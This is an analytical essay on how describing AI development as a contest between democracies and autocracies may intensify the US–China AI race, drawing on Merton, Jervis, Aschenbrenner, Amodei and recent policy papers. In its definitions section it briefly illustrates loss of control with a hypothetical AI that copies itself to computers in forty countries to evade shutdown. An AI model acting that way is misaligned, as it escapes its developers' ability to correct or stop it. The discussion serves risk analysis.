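# The democracy-versus-autocracy framing of AI and its effect on AI races

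## The claim that the framing feeds the danger

The democracy-versus-autocracy framing describes AI development as a contest over who will shape the future, between democracies led by the United States and autocracies, above all China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Many American officials and AI companies describe the technology this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a submission in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, advised the Trump administration on how "American-led AI built on democratic principles" could prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI".

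A framing emphasizes some features of a situation over others, which affects which responses seem natural. People ask about wages when a new chip factory is described as an employer, and about who guards it when it is described as a strategic asset. Both descriptions are true, so a framing can steer people badly even if it contains no false statements.

Critics of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing hold that it helps bring about the catastrophe it warns of. Their argument runs through three effects:

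1. The rival feels threatened. If American leaders say that AI will settle which political system survives, Chinese leaders have reason to treat each American advance as a danger and to hurry their own work.
2. Safety measures look like concessions. A test that delays an American model by three months becomes three months handed to an autocracy.
3. Agreement with the rival looks futile or wrong. It looks futile if autocracies cheat, and wrong if a deal helps such a government to last.

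All three effects push developers to go faster, which raises the risk of a war between the two powers or of an AI system that nobody can stop. They also strengthen one another. If Chinese laboratories speed up out of fear, Americans see the acceleration that their leaders predicted, and the next proposal for a safety test or a treaty gets less support.

### The terms of the argument

An AI race is competition in which developers or states speed up their AI work because they expect a rival to get ahead. For example, a company might release a model with its safety tests half done because it hears that a competitor will launch next week. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) traces such races to nations and corporations that feel they have to build fast to survive. A developer can race against a rival that is standing still if it believes the rival is moving, so words could affect the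 outcome by changing what developers believe.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system might complete a research institute's ten-year programme in a week. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, if a system copied itself to computers in forty countries before its developers noticed that it was pursuing the wrong goal, shutting down their own data centre would not stop it.

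A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state would have one if its AI could find and disable all its opponents' nuclear missiles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which requires "complete world domination". According to the same essay, advocates of racing seldom use the term. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority" instead.

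The case for taking risks in an AI race depends largely on how much the winner gains. If the leader gains total and lasting power, coming second is a disaster and almost any haste looks excusable, but the case is much weaker if the leader gains only a few years of advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers.

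### Three kinds of rivalry

People use the word "race" for at least three kinds of rivalry, and the argument concerns only one of them directly.

Economic competition is the ordinary kind, in which firms and countries compete for customers, researchers and market share, and the loser of one round can win the next. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses cars as an example, noting that no part of American automobile policy rests on winning a "car race" against China. If a Chinese carmaker outsells an American one, the American company can win buyers back with a better model.

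A national race has a finish line, or at least some people think it does. The Trump administration opens its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", Transformer reports. That statement doesn't depend on how the United States or its rival chooses its government, and any state could say the same about itself.

Describing AI competition as a contest between political systems adds the claim that self-government is at stake, perhaps for everyone and perhaps permanently. The argument that the framing feeds the danger is about this description.

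PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, a German research group's summary of a 2025 article by Stefka Schmid and three co-authors, places AI somewhere between the two kinds of race. Governments mix economic and security interests with a wish for status, and they rarely take opportunities to cooperate. Critics of the arms-race framing can still accept that countries compete. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, Verity Harding accepts that nations will inevitably compete over AI. She objects only to treating that competition as an arms race, which she thinks encourages nationalism and closes off collaboration.

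The distinction between a national race and a contest of political systems is harder to maintain here, because most critics attack race talk in general. Much of their criticism also applies to the democracy-versus-autocracy framing, which usually includes a race claim. But that doesn't show that the part about democracy does extra damage. It would probably matter most where it raises the stakes. A government can bargain with a rival whose victory would mean losing markets, but bargaining is harder, and harder to justify at home, if the rival's victory would end freedom.

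### A prophecy that makes itself true

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a description that produces the thing it describes. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he wrote that it begins as a false definition of a situation, which prompts new behaviour that makes the definition come true. His example is an invented bank in 1932, which is sound when a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings before the money runs out, and the withdrawals ruin the bank.

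Merton also gave an example much closer to AI races, in which two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

By definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false. In the AI case, the false claim would have to be that China is already racing to build superintelligence, or that one side's gain must be the other's ruin, since the claim that China is an autocracy is hardly false. If those two claims were true before any American official made them, the framing might still do harm, for instance by discouraging safety work, but it would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

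Merton also saw a problem with evidence. He warned that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. If the United States and China end up in a headlong race, both those who predicted it and those who blamed the prediction will feel vindicated.

Merton tried to tell cause from effect by looking for places where a group's treatment had changed. White trade unionists in his day excluded black workers from their unions, saying that black workers broke strikes. Unemployed, many black workers had little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs. In industries where the unions later admitted them, black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Nobody can rerun relations between Washington and Beijing with different speeches, so evidence about AI has to come from less direct sources, such as formal models, experiments and the record of the Cold War.

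In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that the predicted event never happens. Defenders of the democracy-versus-autocracy framing can fairly argue that the warning that an autocracy might win is a prophecy of this kind, because it rouses democracies to prevent that outcome. Merton's theory allows for both kinds of prophecy without indicating which to expect.

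### From race talk to the triple risk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) brought the argument into the academic literature with their conference paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They assessed the risks of both the AI race narrative and an actual competitive race, including incentives to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also wrote that the narrative reflected real changes, including industry's competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement of ambitious goals for leadership in AI.

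Their distinction matters because the two sets of risks call for different remedies. If a legislator votes down a testing requirement because "China won't wait" when no Chinese laboratory is close to the system in question, talk of a race has done harm even though no race is under way. Two laboratories could also race without ever mentioning each other in public, by watching each other's hiring and trimming their safety tests to match, and better language would not stop them. The strong form of the critics' argument requires that talk of a race starts one or makes it worse. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) published an early version of that claim, which held that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems.

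Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the claim most fully in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, eight years after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They discuss a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and then to superintelligence. They think such a race would expose the United States to three dangers.

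One danger of racing is being overtaken. At most one party can win a race, and nothing guarantees that the winner will be American. This point has some force against people who want to race because they fear Chinese dominance. If China is not yet racing at full speed, provoking it to do so creates the competitor they fear.

Another danger is war. Racing rivals would automate their armed forces sooner and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state might even let a machine make launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent for this. A rival's AI is also much harder to assess than its missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each enter a confrontation expecting to win. And a state that saw its rival nearing a decisive strategic advantage might attack to prevent it.

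Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this last possibility. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. The danger of war therefore depends on leaders taking superintelligence very seriously. Complacency would keep the peace, but it could also lead them to neglect the risk of AI escaping control.

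Loss of control is the one risk with no counterpart in earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues assume that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race would leave less time, money and staff for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Secrecy would make public debate harder. American and Chinese researchers would find it harder to work together on safety, and the least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone. Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that one side can at least get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI, in which case rushing is the losing move.

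Political systems enter the argument most clearly through the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang explain its logic. People who thought defeat by communism was worse than the risk of nuclear war were willing to run that risk. Officials who think the same way about AI might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of it if the alternative is to fall behind. The worse a rival's victory seems, the greater the risk that seems reasonable to prevent it. Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also call it reasonable to worry that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

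Their case is stronger on what a race would do than on whether talk of a race would cause one. They judge that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. To support the second claim, they cite Grace Werner's Palladium essay *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, in which she writes that if China takes the threat of Western domination through AI seriously, it might well act pre-emptively. This is a plausible conjecture about how the Chinese leadership would reason, but neither they nor Werner tests it.

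### What each link needs

The framing can worsen the race by making China feel threatened only if Chinese leaders take American words as evidence of American intentions and respond by speeding up their AI work. The words must also add something to what Beijing already learns from American chip restrictions and military budgets. States can alarm each other through purely defensive steps, a problem scholars call the security dilemma, and some theorists think two powers of this size would be rivals however they described each other. If those theorists are right, the framing may add little to the threat China already perceives.

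The claim that the framing harms safety holds only if some decisions would have gone the other way without it. Transformer reports that in 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". This shows that people used the argument, but not whether it changed any votes or only gave companies a respectable reason to oppose a law they already disliked. The claim also requires that the lost measure would have made AI safer, since delaying a release protects nobody unless developers use the time to find or fix faults.

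The framing can hinder agreement with the rival only if there is a deal that both governments would accept and keep, and the framing is part of what stands in its way. A treaty might fail even between friendly governments if neither could check what the other was doing in its data centres. For all three effects, it also matters whether a national race with no mention of democracy would have done just as much harm.

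## What the framing says and who uses it

### Why it might matter who leads

People who describe AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies often start from a worry about democracy. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that he expected AI to improve human health almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. He saw some signs that it would do the opposite, because autocrats rely on propaganda and surveillance and AI should make both more effective. He concluded that anyone who wants AI to serve democracy will have to fight for it, and that democracies should have the advantage when powerful AI arrives.

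The fear about repression is that AI could make dictatorships last longer as well as make them harsher. A dictator today needs soldiers, police officers and informers, and any of them may refuse an order or join a coup. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that AI could end this dependence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines robot police and soldiers that obey one leader perfectly, and AI systems that check every citizen for signs of dissent. He thinks a dictatorship with these tools could be permanent, unlike any in the past.

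Aschenbrenner's military argument draws on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He treats the war as an example of what a 20-to-30-year technological lead can do. Superintelligence could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years might be equally decisive. He also expects that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they fired, for example by locating submarines that are now too quiet to find. The Gulf War is poor evidence for that claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

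The countries that lead in AI might also set the rules for everyone else. Amodei wants democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies. For example, a country whose companies supply most of the world's AI could decide whether a foreign police force may buy a system that identifies protesters.

Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants societies to keep the means of finding and correcting their mistakes. This is his answer to the objection that every country thinks its own values deserve to win. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but a population might never remove a dictator whose army consists of machines. This is probably the best moral argument for the framing, but it also applies to an American winner, so it supports a democratic lead only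 as long as the leader stays a democracy. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it, and he hopes that the American tradition of tolerating rival values will hold. Amodei came back to the problem in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where his central demand, The Decoder reports, is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

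### From a federal commission to a corporate wish list

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan American body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, put the framing into an official report in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, with Robert Work as vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that the United States must win the AI competition with China, and that it was "also a values competition" because China uses AI for repression at home and increasingly abroad. They asked for perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, $40 billion for federal AI research, a new technology council in the White House and an academy to train digital specialists for government.

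In *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of its report, the commission argued that the United States could not counter the technology ambitions of authoritarian rivals alone. In another chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, it complained that Washington had led no new lasting coalition to create democratic alternatives. The commission also recommended regular high-level diplomacy with China alongside a technology coalition of allies, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. At least on paper, then, officials could describe AI as a contest of values without giving up on dialogue.

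Three years later, Aschenbrenner dismissed the hope of a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argued that governments that feared superintelligence would also realize that a few months' lag might become permanent, which would give each side a strong incentive to break the agreement and race ahead. He proposed instead that the United States protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, build a lead together with its democratic allies, and use that lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. Axios's 2024 summary of *Situational Awareness* quotes his prediction that superintelligence will become America's "most important national defense project".

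Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen once the CCP "wakes up to AGI", and recommended planning for a full Chinese effort, but he did not claim that China was already racing. He expected China to wake up because of visible progress, such as AI systems that automate software engineering and companies worth $10 trillion. Someone could accept all of this and still suspect that an American national defence project would make China wake up sooner.

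The following month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument in a Washington Post article, which Ma (2024) summarizes in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He recommended better security, many more data centres and power plants, a policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new ways of setting international norms. One model he gave for the norm-setting was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's addresses. He told Axios (2024) at the time that Washington was not taking the situation seriously enough.

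Altman's two futures differ in who controls AI. They leave out the possibility that people lose control of it, which is what most worries critics of racing, and the possibility that the two camps negotiate an arrangement.

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, made a similar appeal to the incoming government in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). They began by noting that both parties in Congress agreed that national security required American leadership in AI. They saw a chance to secure a historic advantage "for the U.S. and the free world". They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel laureates in most scientific fields and could do work such as designing new weapons. They recommended strong export controls and an active American development effort.

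OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House combined the language of democracy with that of national power. OpenAI quoted an executive order in which Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI, then promised that democratic AI would prevail over the CCP's. The submission's five proposals, listed by The American Bazaar, covered regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. OpenAI gave most of them names that appealed to freedom or democracy. For example, it called its proposal for looser copyright rules a strategy to promote "the freedom to learn".

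Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal. The count shows how prominent China was, but not whether OpenAI was worried about it as an autocracy or as a competitor. The range of proposals is more revealing, because a newspaper's claim to payment for its articles seems unrelated to autocracy unless every cost to an American developer counts as a gain for China. In its public summary, OpenAI named both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" as threats to people's freedom to use AI.

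### The entente strategy

Amodei's entente strategy is the most developed plan that the framing has produced. He offered it as his "current guess" and credited a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American think tank, with the name and with roughly the same plan. It works as follows:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It secures its own supply chain, expands quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
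2. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers a growing number of countries a share in AI's benefits, the carrot, if they support its strategy of promoting democracy.
4. The worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by accepting the same bargain, which means they stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.
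5. Democracies use their superior AI to counter autocratic propaganda and to reach people in autocracies with information and AI services that their governments cannot block.

Amodei hopes the result will be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He also draws on the Cold War for the carrot, which he models on Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, treats such talk about AI as part of a wider revival of cold war narratives.

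The offer could be worth a great deal to a poor country outside the coalition. Earlier in the same essay, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, and he guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He also says there that leaving such countries behind would be a terrible moral failure, yet the entente strategy makes a share of the benefits depend on political support. He does not explain how the two fit together, which leaves it unclear whether people in a neutral country would still get a new malaria vaccine, for example.

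It is less clear what an autocracy would have to do under the strategy. Transformer describes the choice as converting to liberal democracy or facing a superior army. Amodei's wording is milder. He asks adversaries to give up competing with democracies and expects political change to come gradually, as information spreads. As part of that change, he hopes everyone will carry an AI version of Srđa Popović that no censor can block. Popović is an activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

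The political analyst Anders Corr (2025) supports the plan in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*. He would offer China AI-enhanced goods and services only if it ended aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. In his account, AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens who had learned about democracy would build a movement strong enough to win reforms. The bargain might be good for China, but it is much less attractive to its leaders, because accepting it would expose them to a campaign that supporters expect to end their rule.

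Corr thought Amodei was the first to publish the idea of offering AI's benefits in exchange for peace and then using AI to break censorship. But Aschenbrenner had published something close to at least the first half four months before Amodei. He pointed to the United States' offer of peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on nuclear weapons, backed by American military power, and called it the only path that history had shown to work.

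Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejects the whole approach. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that it would damage American national security whatever one thinks of its ethics, and reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for wanting to deny China advanced chips even though controlling the release of powerful models would take worldwide action, including by China.

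Amodei's strategy avoids outright contradiction because the coalition wins its lead before it bargains with its adversaries. The complaint still has force for the years before that bargaining. Any safety rules the world needed then would have to work without China, or China would have to accept them from countries openly trying to isolate it.

### American dominance without the democratic coalition

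The second Trump administration describes the goal differently. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race". *The digital race*, an interview from the Chinese business school CKGSB, quotes the plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The executive order that OpenAI drew on names human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Neither the order nor these phrases from the plan give democracy as the purpose.

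An article summarized by the British International Studies Association (BISA) treats a political narrative as a story with a setting, protagonists and a plot, which is useful for comparing the two versions. BISA reports that the American story centres on keeping the lead in AI, which sustains American global leadership and military superiority. In Amodei's version, the protagonists are the democracies, and the plot ends when autocracies accept their terms. In the Action Plan's version, the protagonist is the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described the ending he wanted as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer.

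The two versions can lead to opposite policies on chips. Selling advanced chips to an autocracy looks reckless if it might use AI to defeat freedom. But if winning means everyone uses American products, a Chinese laboratory that depends on American chips is a partial victory. Sacks made that argument, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's new priority as exporting American chips, data storage and AI models around the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has also allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which doesn't fit a consistent policy of racing.

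But this difference may come from officials' beliefs about AGI rather than from the appeal to democracy. Under Joe Biden, several influential officials believed that AGI was near and that whoever reached it first would gain irreversible dominance. Transformer attributes the chip controls partly to these beliefs. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". An official who doesn't expect the race to have a permanent winner has less reason to keep chips from a rival, whatever they think of the CCP.

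The democracy-versus-autocracy framing also does not consistently distinguish the Biden administration from the Trump administration. In his farewell address, Biden said that "America — not China" must lead the world in AI. At a Senate hearing four months later, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites all three, and none of the quoted remarks mentions democracy. Trump's vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that AI must not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship", FOX Business reports in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. He warned against "excessive regulation" in the same speech. Comparing the Biden and Trump years therefore cannot isolate the effect of appealing to democracy.

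The democracy framing may matter more abroad, because an ally can join a coalition of democracies but can hardly share in American dominance. OpenAI kept the language of coalition when it addressed Europeans in June 2025. In *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), it recalled how the United States and Europe had spread democratic values together, and warned of China's "autocratic version of AI".

### How the story spread and who gains

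Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace the American use of this story in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). One of them also wrote the Transformer article, much of which draws on the paper. The paper's evidence consists of testimony to Congress, advertisements, lobbying documents, government contracts and the careers of people who moved between think tanks, companies and the White House.

The framing took hold after July 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began using it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Defence companies used the framing to argue for more military AI, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over those years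 Palantir, which sells data and AI systems to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, received a $249 million contract in 2022.

A different group had more influence on Biden's chip controls. Transformer names RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and Schmidt and his later think tank. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND, CSET, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Several former CSET staff helped design the controls at the White House. Under Trump, the people with access were more often investors and executives from companies such as Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Scale AI. The day after the inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told Trump in a full-page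 newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

These groups want different things. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia wants looser ones. OpenAI wants data centres and access to copyrighted text, and Andreessen Horowitz and Meta have used the rivalry to oppose state regulation. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

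AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the US–China arms race as a "critical asset" for American AI companies, because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from many others. The institute's earlier *US-China AI Race* found that the loudest supporters of the arms-race framing were in the technology industry and the defence establishment. But companies do not control how governments use it. The Internet Governance Project notes that once officials see AI as a matter of national security, they may want to review and license American models as well as shut foreigners out.

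Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can attach the word China to anything and get it done. Her remark suggests that the framing has influence, but people have used it to argue both for and against the same chip controls. It better explains why a proposal gets a hearing than which proposal wins. The documents also cannot show how many officials would have reached the same view of China without lobbying.

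Defenders of the framing can reply that a claim may serve someone's interest and still be true. A company that sells fire alarms profits from fear of fire, but the danger is real. Transformer accepts that some who use the framing sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns. Still, a speaker's interest is a reason to check claims that outsiders cannot easily verify. According to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

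The critics have connections too. Transformer's editor co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, and the publication discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The same foundation funded think tanks that shaped the chip controls and journalism that attacks the framing behind them, so funding is a poor guide to which of them is right. China does use AI for surveillance, even if a defence contractor cites this to win a contract.

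## How a rival can come to feel threatened

### The security dilemma

A country can frighten its neighbours without wanting anything they have. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, traces this to the lack of any authority above states that can enforce their promises. Each state therefore has to protect itself, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Peaceful intentions don't remove it, because a government cannot bind its successors, who will inherit its weapons.

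One of Jervis's examples is Britain's navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough to do so could also raid a rival's coast and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon against the British. Jervis thinks the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but that the British often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

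The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't realize they are in one. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson accepted the comparison. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to NATO was an admission of guilt. An American who sees the US lead in AI as purely protective can easily interpret Chinese objections the same way.

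How badly the dilemma bites depends on two conditions. One is whether attack is easier than defence. Jervis puts this partly in terms of money: if a state can offset a dollar's worth of attacking forces with less than a dollar's worth of defences, it can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the competition settles down. The other condition is whether outsiders can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. A line of forts cannot march into a neighbour's territory, but heavy mobile guns are most useful for smashing forts. The two conditions produce four situations:

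| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell attack from defence** | The most dangerous situation. Peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| **Outsiders can tell attack from defence** | Peaceful states can identify one another, but aggression is still possible. | The safest situation. |

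Leaders act on their beliefs about these conditions, which can be wrong. In 1914, trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favored the defender, but governments hurried to mobilize because they expected whoever moved first to win quickly. Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood their own weapons.

### Applying both tests to AI

Offensive and defensive uses of general-purpose AI are hard to tell apart. A system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into a rival's networks. Jervis's clues mostly concern the physical properties of weapons, such as mobility and range, and a data centre offers few such clues. Rivals may also have less warning of an attack. An aggressor normally has to build and deploy suitable weapons first, and its neighbours can see it doing so, but a state that already had a highly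 capable AI system might only need to give it different instructions.

Some uses of AI are easier to classify than others. An American laboratory that publishes fixes for software Chinese hospitals also run makes both countries safer. But a lead in general-purpose AI is a lead in all its uses, so a rival has to consider the most harmful ones.

It is less certain whether AI will make attack easier, and the answer depends mostly on nuclear weapons. No state can defend its cities against a full nuclear strike, but each can keep enough weapons safe to strike back. Jervis argues that this protects both sides much as strong defences would. An AI lead would therefore be most alarming if it threatened a rival's ability to retaliate, as Aschenbrenner expects it to. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could, besides tracking submarines, find mobile missile launchers or make possible a missile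 shield that let nothing through. Such a shield would make attack easier because the state behind it would not have to fear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Others expect espionage to eliminate any lead before long.

Nobody can check these forecasts yet, so much depends on what leaders believe. A Chinese official who believes Aschenbrenner's claim that a short lead could be decisive has to treat AI as a technology that favours attack. By Jervis's reasoning, states arm fastest and trust each other least when attack has the advantage. This part of the argument does not depend on ideology, since any state would alarm its rivals by announcing that it was about to gain the power to disarm everyone else.

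### What ideological language adds

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Two countries that would both prefer restraint may still race, because the worst outcome for each is to hold back while the other races. A small calculation, using Jervis's ranking of the outcomes but invented numbers, shows how ideology can matter.

Suppose each side values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 1. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Now suppose that a government could lose its political system by holding back alone, so it values that outcome at −7. Restraint is then the better choice only when *p* is above 0.9.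 Both sides still like mutual restraint best and value racing no more than before, but they need far more trust in each other to choose restraint.

Jervis likewise argues that losing to a rival does less harm when the two sides have compatible ideologies, so extreme differences in values make the security dilemma worse. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how much harm losing would do. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

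In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), Mark Haas argued that leaders judge foreign governments partly by ideological distance, meaning how far apart the two sides' beliefs about legitimate government are. The greater the distance, the more dangerous each side appears to the other. One reason is that leaders fear a rival's success will encourage people at home who share its beliefs.

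One side may feel this fear more than the other. Jervis describes how, after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about revolutions abroad because they would not set off unrest in England. In Austria, they would have encouraged groups that wanted to overturn the existing order, so its leading statesman, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise his neighbours' politics. The CCP's position today is probably closer to Austria's. When an American executive calls for the spread of democracy as a statement of ideals, a Chinese official may hear a plan to remove his government. Amodei's entente strategy makes that interpretation easier because it includes getting information past autocracies' censors.

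But Haas's theory also poses a problem for critics of the framing, because ideological distance would exist even if no American mentioned it. The framing does extra harm only if it suggests something more, such as that Washington intends to act on the difference.

Ideological language can also affect how each side explains the other's behaviour. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Jervis's earlier work describe a common bias in which states blame a rival's bad behaviour on its nature and credit its good behaviour to their own pressure. Suppose a Chinese laboratory postponed a powerful model for safety reasons. An American who already believed that autocracies only respond to force could conclude that export controls were working and should be tightened. China would then have gained nothing from the laboratory's caution and would have less reason to be cautious next time. States can have this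 bias without ideology, but a theory that autocracies are hostile by nature gives them a ready explanation for a rival's bad behaviour.

A contest between political systems also sorts other countries into camps. Democracy Digest quotes a Foreign Affairs writer who says that states such as Singapore and Vietnam neither have nor want a system like America's, and that boasting about democracy can put them off. The same writer says Chinese leader Xi Jinping avoids describing the competition to other countries as an existential battle of worldviews, which leaves them free to deal with both sides. Jervis notes that a state's sense of danger depends partly on how many enemies it expects to fight at once, so a coalition of wealthy democracies is more alarming to China than the United States alone.

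On the other hand, Jervis thinks that coalitions of roughly equal members usually defend what they have, because they would quarrel over the gains from conquest. A coalition might therefore reassure China, if its members could restrain one another. This argument is less convincing for a coalition in which American companies own most of the leading AI systems. Jervis also notes that most major campaigns of expansion were each waged by a single dominant nation.

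In their Foreign Affairs article *The Clash of Systems?* (2021), Thomas Pepinsky and Jessica Chen Weiss urged Washington to avoid an ideological competition with Beijing because they thought it could help create the adversary that Americans feared. At a panel reported in CSIS's *Are the United States and China in an Ideological Competition?*, Weiss said that China had not tried to export revolution or topple democracy since Mao Zedong. She thought it wanted "a world safe for autocracy" and secure CCP rule at home. Their case depends on China having such aims, because a government that does has reason to become less confrontational if nobody threatens its system.

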